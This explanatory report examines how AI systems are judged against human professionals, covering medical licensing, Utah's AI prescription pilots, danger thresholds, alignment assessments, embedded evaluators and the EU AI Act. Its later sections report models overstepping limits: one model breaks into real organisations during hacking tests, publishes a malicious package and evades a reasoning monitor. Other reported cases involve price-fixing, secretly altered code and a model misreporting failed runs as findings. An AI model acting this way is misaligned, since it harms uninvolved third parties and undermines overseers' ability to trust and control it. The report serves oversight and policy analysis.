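One objection to these proposals is that models don't reason as doctors do, so their exam scores are misleading. For example, models' scores can fall sharply when researchers alter the questions. Bressman has since accepted much of this, writing that passing a board-style exam is "no longer a meaningful benchmark". He wants developers to measure AI-specific risks before patients use a system, including invented facts, flattery and answers that vary unpredictably. AI systems would then be licensed under a separate system from doctors. Bergman could reply that the exam in his proposal is only a first screen. But a supervised period, like any trial, can miss a rare fault, so a regulator would still need to test for known faults.

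Rittenberg, Perlis and Inouye (2025), in *Applying Clinical Licensure Principles to Artificial Intelligence*, doubt whether regulators have the expertise to judge AI. Medical boards know how to judge doctors, but it isn't clear that anyone could build a similarly knowledgeable body for AI. Bergman would fund the federal office with fees from developers and have it set standards with the bodies that accredit hospitals and medical training. The fees could pay for engineers, but an office that depends on developers for its budget may be reluctant to refuse them.

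Rittenberg and colleagues also ask who would be responsible for errors. Under the first proposal, the supervising clinician and the hospital would be liable when a system has a restricted licence or does higher-risk work. As the system gained autonomy, liability would pass to the developer. This puts liability on whoever has most control, but hospitals could then have a financial reason to prefer systems that no doctor checks, because they would no longer pay for errors their doctors overlook.

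A regulator can also learn little from an exam result about what happens when patients use a system themselves. In the randomised study by Bean and colleagues, people using chatbots named a relevant condition far less often than the chatbots did alone. The study used ten scenarios written by doctors, and the models were GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+. The models alone chose the right level of care, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, 56.3% of the time, while their users did so at most 44.2% of the time. Newer models may ask better questions and narrow this gap. To find out, a regulator would need to include ordinary patients in the supervised period and record what they did after the conversation.

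### Whether a doctor must stay in the loop

Doctors disagree about what should happen after an AI system's supervised period ends. In August 2026 the American Medical Association (AMA), which represents doctors, published a framework that keeps them central to patient care. Its chief executive, John Whyte, told Axios that "physicians have to be in the loop" (*Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*). The same week, Emanuel and several co-authors argued in JAMA that autonomous AI will probably be ready for some medical tasks by 2030, and that having doctors check it will then make care worse.

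Their argument depends on how often doctors overrule AI when it is right. Suppose a doctor catches 40% of an AI system's errors but also overturns 1% of its correct answers. If the system is wrong in 500 of 10,000 cases, the doctor corrects 200 errors and adds 95, leaving 395. If the system is wrong in only 100 cases, the same doctor corrects 40 and adds 99, leaving 159. In general, checking reduces errors only if

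c × e > w × (1 − e)

where e is the system's error rate, c is the share of its errors that the doctor catches, and w is the share of correct answers that the doctor overturns. With these figures, the doctor helps only while the system is wrong in more than about 2.4% of cases.

However, w can change. A doctor who learns to trust the system and overturns only 0.2% of its correct answers would add only about 20 errors in the second case, and checking would help again. A hospital could also require a second doctor to confirm each veto. Errors also differ in severity, so preventing one fatal overdose may be worth several unnecessary blood tests. Vaccaro and colleagues' review of earlier experiments partly supports the JAMA paper, since people tended to make the AI's results worse on tasks where it outperformed them.

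The claim that AI is already better than doctors at real medical work is also disputed. The cardiologist Eric Topol replied that this "remains unproven", because the studies cited in JAMA mostly used simulated cases. Southwick (2026), in *Ezekiel Emanuel*, reports that Emanuel agrees that more real-world studies are needed, as well as better data on how often doctors misdiagnose patients. Two of the co-authors also have business interests in the answer. Vinod Khosla was an early investor in OpenAI, and his son Neal runs a company that provides primary care online.

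### Utah's prescription pilots

Without waiting for a federal system, Utah passed a law in 2024 that lets its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy temporarily waive state rules so that companies can test AI products. In January 2026 Doctronic began using AI to renew prescriptions under such a waiver, so its system had the state's permission, unlike the chatbot that claimed a Pennsylvania medical licence.

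A patient confirms their identity and photographs the label of their current medicine. The system checks a national pharmacy database, then asks about side effects, allergies, other drugs and recent changes in health. It either renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the request to a doctor. It can't change a dose or renew controlled drugs such as opioids. The list of about 190 approved drugs includes vitamins, but also antidepressants and blood thinners.

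The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out three stages of review. Later pilots have similar stages:

| Pilot | Doctor approves each case first | Doctor reviews each case afterwards | Later review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic, renewals | First 250 patients | Next 1,000 patients | 5–10% of renewals each month |
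| Legion, psychiatric renewals | First 250 requests | Next 1,000 requests | Samples, and audits after incidents |
| Nolla, first prescriptions for acne | First 100 patients | 500 patients, reviewed daily | A sample each week |

The state has since described Doctronic's first stage as covering 250 prescriptions in each drug class, which would mean many more reviews. For the second stage, Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company will sample 10% of cases, although the agreement requires a review of every one. If the second stage contained five serious errors, a 10% sample would have a 59% chance of missing all of them.

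The state's medical licensing board learned of the pilot only after it had begun. On April 20, 2026, 11 of its 14 members signed a letter calling for the pilot's immediate suspension. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) argued that every renewal requires a clinical judgment, because a dose may need changing or a new drug may interact with the old one. Without that judgment, patients could stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

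State officials refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) said that doctors had reviewed the plan before launch and were still approving every renewal, and that the board should have agreed its letter in a public meeting. The board unanimously ratified the letter in a public meeting in May, according to the Utah Medical Board's *Meeting Minutes* (2026). The pilot continued, and the board and the AI office later formed a joint working group. The American College of Physicians (2026) wrote to the board in June, urging it to press for strong safeguards and continued oversight by doctors.

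The dispute is partly about which doctors the system should be compared with. The board described what a careful doctor owes a patient at each renewal, while Doctronic's proposal described what doctors often do, which is renew a prescription without speaking to the patient. A system that asks eight sets of questions could improve on the usual practice and still fall short of the board's standard.

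### What the agreement rates mean

In May, the state published results for the pilot's first five months. Of every 100 requests, the AI approved 72 and passed 28 to a doctor. Doctronic's own doctors agreed with 91% of the approvals and wanted more information, such as lab results, for the other 9%. They agreed with 69% of the referrals and thought the rest were overly cautious. The doctors and the AI agreed on about 85 of every 100 requests. According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the AI office welcomed the excess caution and said it wasn't in a hurry to reduce it.

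The state also reported that at least one doctor found the renewal appropriate in 97% of the approved cases. For this figure, a second doctor reviewed only the cases in which the first had wanted more information, and sided with the AI in about two thirds of them. Rechecking only the disagreements can raise the agreement rate but never lower it. The results do suggest that doctors often disagree with each other about renewals, so no system could agree with all of them.

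The agreement with Doctronic requires the company to report agreement rates but sets no pass mark for them. TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot* reports that Legion does have a pass mark, which requires doctors to agree with its system in more than 98% of the first 250 requests and then in 99% of the next 1,000. The first stage therefore allows at most four disagreements. A system with a true agreement rate of 97% would pass that stage about 13% of the time, and one with a rate of 99% would fail it about 11% of the time. On the published figures, Doctronic would have fallen short of Legion's pass mark by either measure, though the two companies may count disagreements differently.

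Utah has used some AI-specific tests as well. In its *Regulatory Relief Process*, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy asks applicants with generative AI to list the cases they used to try to break their own system. Outside testers also attacked Doctronic's system and found potential vulnerabilities. The state's status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, reports that the safeguards make harm to typical users much less likely and that hard limits block controlled drugs. After about three months, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents, but it had no robust evidence of benefits either.

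### From renewals to first prescriptions

In October 2026 Utah went further and began a pilot in which AI writes first prescriptions. Adults with mild or moderate acne can get creams and other topical treatments through an app from Nolla Health. The system chooses from approved treatments using photographs and answers to set questions, and can't prescribe pills. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports the company's figure that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the system's recommendations in real cases. The pilot runs until October 5, 2027.

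Acne creams are less dangerous than blood thinners, but writing a first prescription requires more of an AI system than renewing one. When Doctronic's AI renews a drug, a clinician has already made the diagnosis. Nolla's AI has to recognise when a rash isn't acne or a spot needs a dermatologist. A useful AI-specific test would measure how often it prescribes an acne cream when given photographs of other skin conditions, taken in poor light and on different skin colours.

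The state can waive only its own laws. The law professor Sara Gerke asks whether Nolla's system is a medical device under federal law and, if so, whether it had the FDA's permission. The same question applies to Doctronic. *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026), an Associated Press story republished by ABC News, reports that Doctronic's executives wouldn't tell the agency whether they had sought approval. They regard their AI as part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate, but Bressman thinks it meets the FDA's definition of a device.

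### What the reviews can detect

Reviewing a prescription before it goes out protects the patient it is for, while reviewing it afterwards mainly protects later patients, because the first may already have taken the drug. Both kinds of review can detect frequent errors that are visible in the case file, such as an approval despite a recorded allergy, but they are much worse at detecting rare errors. If one renewal in 1,000 is seriously wrong, there is a 29% chance that none of Doctronic's first 1,250 patients, with one renewal each, will have such an error. In the third stage, if ten serious errors occur in a month, a 5% sample has a 60% chance of missing all of them.

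More reviews wouldn't solve every problem, because the doctors judge the information the AI collected. If a patient forgets to mention kidney disease and the AI doesn't ask the right question, the file looks fine and the doctor agrees with the AI. The board's chair, Alan Smith, raised this concern at the May meeting. The pharmacy database helps with missing drugs but not with missing diagnoses or test results. In a May *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the AI office considered whether to require access to patients' health records, weighing the benefits against the fact that doctors often have little information when they renew prescriptions.

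Doctors may also agree with the AI too readily. A doctor who sees that the AI has approved a renewal may look less carefully for reasons to refuse it, and Doctronic pays the doctors who review its system. The state has begun an independent review. It could also add some deliberately wrong approvals to the reviewers' queue, before anything reaches a pharmacy, and count how many the reviewers catch.

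The reviews stop being informative if the company changes the system after it passes them. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can tune the system to approve more requests, and his co-founder hopes to add more drugs. Michelle Mello, a health-law scholar at Stanford, warns of "scope creep", in which vendors make significant changes that get less scrutiny than the original system did. Rerunning the first stage after each major change would address her concern, but each rerun would require 250 more reviews by doctors.

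Mello also finds the contract unclear about Doctronic's accountability for injuries. Under the contract, patients keep their right to sue, but the state has promised not to discipline a doctor merely for being the named prescriber of an AI renewal if the doctor had no contact with the patient. Once doctors stop approving each renewal in advance, there may therefore be no one who could lose a licence over a careless one.

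Finally, the company only has to report harm it knows about, and it may not find out if a patient who reacts badly to a renewed drug goes to a hospital unfamiliar with Doctronic. The pilot also doesn't measure how often renewals by doctors cause harm. Utah could measure both rates of harm by randomly assigning willing patients to the AI or to a doctor who conducts a new interview, and following everyone for six months. If doctors' renewals led to serious harm in 1% of patients, the trial would need about 2,300 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a rate twice as high with AI.

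## General-purpose AI models

A regulator approving a driving system can compare it with a human driver. A general-purpose AI model, such as Claude or the GPT models behind ChatGPT, may draft a contract in one conversation and repair a program in the next, and no human licence covers both. A regulator could require the model to qualify separately as a lawyer, a doctor and an accountant. But people need no licence for much of the work these models do, including programming, research and office work, where employers and clients decide what is acceptable.

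With no human licensing standard to apply to general-purpose AI models, the companies that build them and outside assessors compare them with people mainly to measure capability. They judge the models' behaviour mostly with AI-specific tests.

### Danger thresholds based on human work

The leading developers publish safety frameworks that define which abilities would make a model dangerous and what precautions the company would then take. Several frameworks describe those abilities in terms of human jobs. In the April 2025 version of its framework, OpenAI set one threshold at a model that helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career research engineer as an assistant. Google DeepMind's September 2025 version sets one at a model that can fully automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at a comparable cost. Anthropic used to ask whether a model could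 replace an entry-level researcher who works remotely, and has since changed its threshold, most recently in its August 2026 risk report. The companies watch for these abilities because a model that can do AI research could speed up the development of more powerful models, leaving less time to make them safe.

Under these thresholds, a model that reaches the level of a competent AI researcher triggers stricter precautions, whereas a person who reaches the level of a competent doctor gets a licence to practise. The dangerous mistake is therefore to score a model too low, and a developer may prefer a low score because precautions cost money.

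Assessors therefore try to find the most a model can do, which is hard when it solves their hardest problems. In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some tasks that none of the public models METR had tested could solve, so the tasks couldn't measure the upper limit of its abilities. METR still judged that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but it relied partly on past trends and information from Anthropic.

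The choice of threshold matters because doing researchers' work is different from speeding up research. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a critic's list that includes Anthropic's figure that Claude leads 26% of the company's AI development work. If Claude did that share instantly and everything else took as long as before, projects would finish only 1 / (1 − 0.26) ≈ 1.35 times as fast. A model could therefore do the whole job of some junior researchers without speeding up research much, if the company's slowest step is something else, such as waiting for computers to finish an experiment.

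Well-informed assessors can disagree about whether a model has crossed a threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of July 15 was low, but thinks those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

### An employer's own standard

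Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, has tested models by the standard it applies to its own staff. The tasks come from its regular work and include designing graphics and planning research projects. Each task has a list of criteria that an employee's work would have to meet, and a score of 100% means that Epoch could hand the task over to the model.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both averaged 65% in October 2026. Epoch would have rejected or returned every piece of work if an employee had submitted it. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the answer length limit so low that 22% of runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. Its conclusion alone could have misled a reader, so a manager would have had to check the set-up as well.

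In November, Epoch published results for six models, including two newer ones. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six met the employee standard on any task. Graded by hand, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 about 82%. Two Claude models did reach a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and struggled to pick out the main findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people, which is a good reason not to use them as graders.

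A model can have a high average score without producing any acceptable work. If a task has 20 criteria and a model has an independent 82% chance of meeting each one, it meets all 20 only about 2% of the time (0.82²⁰ ≈ 0.019). In practice, failures tend to cluster in the harder criteria, so a model can score 82% on every task without meeting all the criteria on any of them.

The results also don't match the models' ranks on benchmarks. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie on Epoch's index, which combines many benchmarks, but they were 17 points apart at Epoch's work. The mismatch was smaller for the previous pair. GPT-6 Astra led Fable 5.1 on the index by 166 to 164 (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*), but they tied at Epoch's work. An employer who chose a model by its rank on the index could easily have picked the worse one for this job.

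A different employer might rank the models differently. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) report that GPT-6.2 Astra came first on a set of 206 tasks in fields such as chip design, finance and law. For the Remote Labor Index, human judges compare each AI's work on freelance projects with a paid professional's. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Fable 5 did at least as well as the professional on 15.8% of projects, up from 2.5% for the best system when the index began.

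Epoch's score also understates how much of the group's work AI can do. Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and the group now partly automates that step. If Epoch keeps removing tasks that models have mastered, the average could stay near 65% while AI does more of its work.

### How an alignment assessment works

Developers also need to know whether a model that can do the work will behave properly while doing it. They investigate this with an alignment assessment and publish the results in a system card, a document released with a new model. In one business simulation, Claude Fable 5 took part in price-fixing and found justifications for it, although it had earlier called the practice unethical.

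An assessment of this kind starts with a behaviour the developer wants to rule out and a situation that encourages it. For instance, the model might manage a shop and get a message from a competitor suggesting that both raise their prices. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues used high-stakes simulations to study four other failures. In some simulations, AI agents secretly changed code, helped users commit fraud, or mislabelled transcripts to influence what happened later.

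The assessors run the scenario many times, because a model may refuse in one run and agree in the next. They usually have another AI model read the transcripts and flag bad behaviour. They then change one detail, such as whether the model is told that the agreement is illegal, and repeat the runs. They may also interrupt a run to ask the model what is happening, or examine its internal activity for signs that its reasoning differs from what it writes. Finally, people decide how serious the behaviour is.

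Comparisons between versions of a scenario are more reliable than the rates themselves. Suppose the model fixes prices in 10% of runs when nobody mentions the law and in 5% when someone does, but the grading model misses 30% of the bad transcripts. The assessors will see 7% and 3.5%. They can still tell that mentioning the law halves the rate, but both figures are too low.

An assessment of this kind has no human baseline and usually no pass mark. Nobody puts a few hundred shop managers through the same simulation, so a model's rate of 5% could be better or worse than theirs. Companies mostly compare a new model with earlier ones, which shows whether behaviour is improving but not whether it is good enough.

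The rules of conduct that companies publish do refer to human standards. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, a long document from January 2026 on how the model should behave, suggests asking what a highly ethical, conscientious and effective professional would do in Claude's position, then adjusting for the ways Claude differs from a person. It also warns against faults seen in AI models. For example, Claude should avoid reasoning towards whatever conclusion lets it finish a task, and should be especially careful before deciding that a situation isn't real. The constitution therefore combines a human standard of conduct with AI-specific additions, while the tests of whether Claude follows it are AI-specific. Anthropic writes the rules, trains the model to follow them and reports how well it does.

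### Break-ins during cybersecurity tests

In 2026, Claude models broke into real organisations' computer systems during tests of their hacking skills. Anthropic disclosed three incidents in July, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), and a fourth in September. The September report, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, describes what Anthropic found when it investigated the first three in depth.

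In each test, a model had to break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve a hidden piece of data. The instructions said that the model had no internet access, but an outside firm had misconfigured the test, so the model could reach the internet. Mythos 5 read that someone at the fictional company would periodically install a program that didn't yet exist on PyPI, a public library of software. It decided to publish a malicious program there under the missing program's name.

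PyPI requires an email address to register, so Mythos 5 tried many email providers, looked for a phone number and for cryptocurrency to buy one, and then found a free email service that PyPI hadn't blocked. Fifteen outside systems, probably all belonging to security firms that scan new software, installed its program. One system leaked its passwords, and Mythos 5 used them to enter that firm's live database. PyPI removed the program within an hour.

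This showed impressive skill. But companies that hire security professionals to break into their systems permit them to attack only certain targets, and a professional who broke into an uninvolved firm could go to prison. The test's instructions didn't specify which systems Mythos 5 could attack, and a careful professional in that position would have asked or stopped.

At first, Anthropic thought that the models had attacked real targets because they believed everything was simulated, which was what Mythos 5 kept writing. It changed its mind after rerunning parts of the incident with small changes:

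| Change | What the researchers measured | Without the change | With the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence shown one piece at a time, out of context | Pieces the model judged to be real | 1% | 79% |
| Strong hints that the internet was real, before it committed to its plan | Runs in which it said the target might be real | 11% | 88% |
| The same hints | Runs in which it acted outside the test environment | about 45% | about 45% |
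| Reminder of which systems it could attack, just before its next action | Runs in which it stopped | 0% | 90% |
| The same reminder, three turns earlier | Runs in which it stopped | 0% | 40% |
| Question described as private | Answers admitting possible real harm | 13% | 27% |

The third row is the most worrying. The hints changed what Mythos 5 said about its situation but not what it did. Only an explicit statement that a computer was on the public internet always stopped it from uploading the program by its original route, and in 22% of those runs it looked for a simulated way to upload it. Anthropic concluded that the model had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that let it continue. A court applying the objective standard in negligence could reach much the same conclusion without deciding what Mythos 5 believed.

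The other models failed differently. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it had permission to attack, partly because the company shared a name with the fictional one. It attacked much less often when researchers added signs that nobody had authorised the attack. An unreleased research model stopped as soon as it realised its target was real, but it carried on in most reruns. Clearer instructions might therefore have prevented the Opus incident, but they seem less dependable for Mythos 5, which often ignored a reminder after a few more turns.

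Anthropic's tests before release gave no warning of misconduct this serious. The company had never tried an exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of reality with signs of simulation, but it has now added such an exercise. In a replica of the incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that the situation was simulated, so the 30% is hard to interpret.

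One of Anthropic's new monitors would also have missed the Mythos 5 incident. This monitor reads a model's written reasoning after the fact, and it accepted the argument that the environment was simulated. The company's new live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, caught the behaviour reliably. Tests of monitors should therefore include reasoning that is wrong but convincing.

The four incidents involved seven runs, and a search of 481 million transcripts found no others as severe. The rate is low partly because most of those transcripts showed no signs of internet access, so the model couldn't have attacked anyone outside. The UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access in a separate hacking test. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions beyond the test's scope that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment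 assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). A regulator learns more from how often a model misbehaves when it has the opportunity than from its rate across all runs.

### METR's review of the risk report

In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic makes something close to a safety case that misalignment is unlikely to lead to a catastrophe. It argues that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and very unlikely to have severe and pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed, and that its safeguards would probably prevent most other kinds of misalignment from causing a catastrophe.

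In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR's Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) tentatively agreed that the risk was low as of July 2026, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

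An argument that a model is safe because its capabilities are limited may reach the right conclusion, but it provides little evidence about how the model tends to behave. It also has to be reassessed for every new model, since it stops applying once capabilities grow. If the next model is capable enough to cause a catastrophe, Anthropic will need much better evidence about its behaviour to support the same rating, and METR doubted that the present methods could supply it.

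The review also had limits, because Jurkovic and colleagues relied only on the internal version of the report and Anthropic had the right to veto publication. Anthropic ultimately redacted nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions. METR had far more access but less freedom to publish when it investigated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers, so readers can't check most of the reasons for METR's conclusions.

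Anthropic argued in its February 2026 report that the risk of its models automating research was very low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report didn't adequately support this conclusion, and METR then expected Anthropic to revise the public version. An assessor can therefore improve a company's argument even if it can't stop a release.

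### Assessors inside the companies

Outside assessors used to receive a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because a company may use a dangerous model internally for months beforehand. Testing the model alone also can't reveal risks that depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model. Apollo, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, has an interest in this conclusion, but the 2026 break-ins support it, since they happened during the developer's own testing.

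In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR staff access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo, the research organisation Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models. Six people from Apollo will spend four months looking for attempts by models to undermine OpenAI's control over them or their successors (Apollo Research, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). Transluce has six weeks on site to study how well OpenAI's own alignment tests detect behaviours such as deception (Transluce, *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*).

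OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised employee-level access in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays in publication. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but thinks the pilot breaks Altman's promise. Apollo won the right to describe publicly the conditions and limits of its work, so readers should at least learn what it wasn't allowed to see.

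Some critics doubt that such arrangements can work at all. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared embedded assessors to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) replies that METR has too few staff, too many social ties to the company, and no authority that Anthropic can't take away. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it shares a building with some of them.

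METR's public disagreements with Anthropic are evidence against the charge that it is too close to the company, though they don't reveal what it might have missed. The objection about staffing is stronger. Six people each reading one transcript a minute, eight hours a day, would need more than 450 years to read the 481 million that Anthropic searched. They have to rely on AI to choose what to read, and on the company to provide complete records. The objection about authority is the strongest, because AI companies agreed to these arrangements voluntarily, whereas a bank can't dismiss its supervisors. A law could instead require access and let a regulator choose the assessors.

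### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has separate rules for high-risk uses of AI and for the most capable general-purpose models. High-risk uses include selecting job applicants, grading students and deciding who gets credit, as well as safety functions in products such as medical devices. If a company builds a recruitment tool on a general-purpose model, the tool has to meet the high-risk rules even though the model has no single purpose.

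Under Article 15, a high-risk system must have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and perform consistently throughout its life. Its maker must state its accuracy in the instructions. Where relevant, it must also be protected against attacks such as tampering with its training data or feeding it inputs crafted to cause errors. These protections are AI-specific, since human recruiters are not checked for either weakness.

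The article doesn't refer to human performance. The maker of a tool that picks the best applicant 70% of the time has to declare that figure, but needn't show that recruiters do worse. The Act mentions people mainly as supervisors, who must be able to understand the system's limits and override it. Whether 70% is "appropriate" depends on the system's purpose and on technical standards, so those standards or a court could still introduce a human baseline.

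The Act's rules for the most capable models apply to those with "systemic risk", meaning that they could cause large-scale harm across the EU. The legal test is how a model's capabilities compare with those of the most advanced models, and a model is presumed to qualify if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Neither the comparison nor the threshold refers to human performance. A model could outperform every human expert at some dangerous task and still fall below the threshold if its developer trained it efficiently, although the European Commission could still designate it.

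Developers of these models must evaluate them, including by attacking them to find weaknesses. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 explains how to comply. Its suggested methods include human uplift studies, which measure how much better people do at a dangerous task with a model's help than without it. These studies use human performance to measure a model's danger, much as the companies' own frameworks do.

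The duties for general-purpose models began on August 2, 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them with fines a year later. Developers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2, 2027 to comply. The high-risk rules were due to start in August 2026 for uses such as hiring and in August 2027 for AI in products. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay, and in May 2026 negotiators for the Parliament and the member states agreed to move the dates to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028. A developer of a leading model already has to test it for systemic risks, but under the new timetable a company that uses the same model to reject job applicants doesn't have to meet the Act's accuracy requirement until December 2027.
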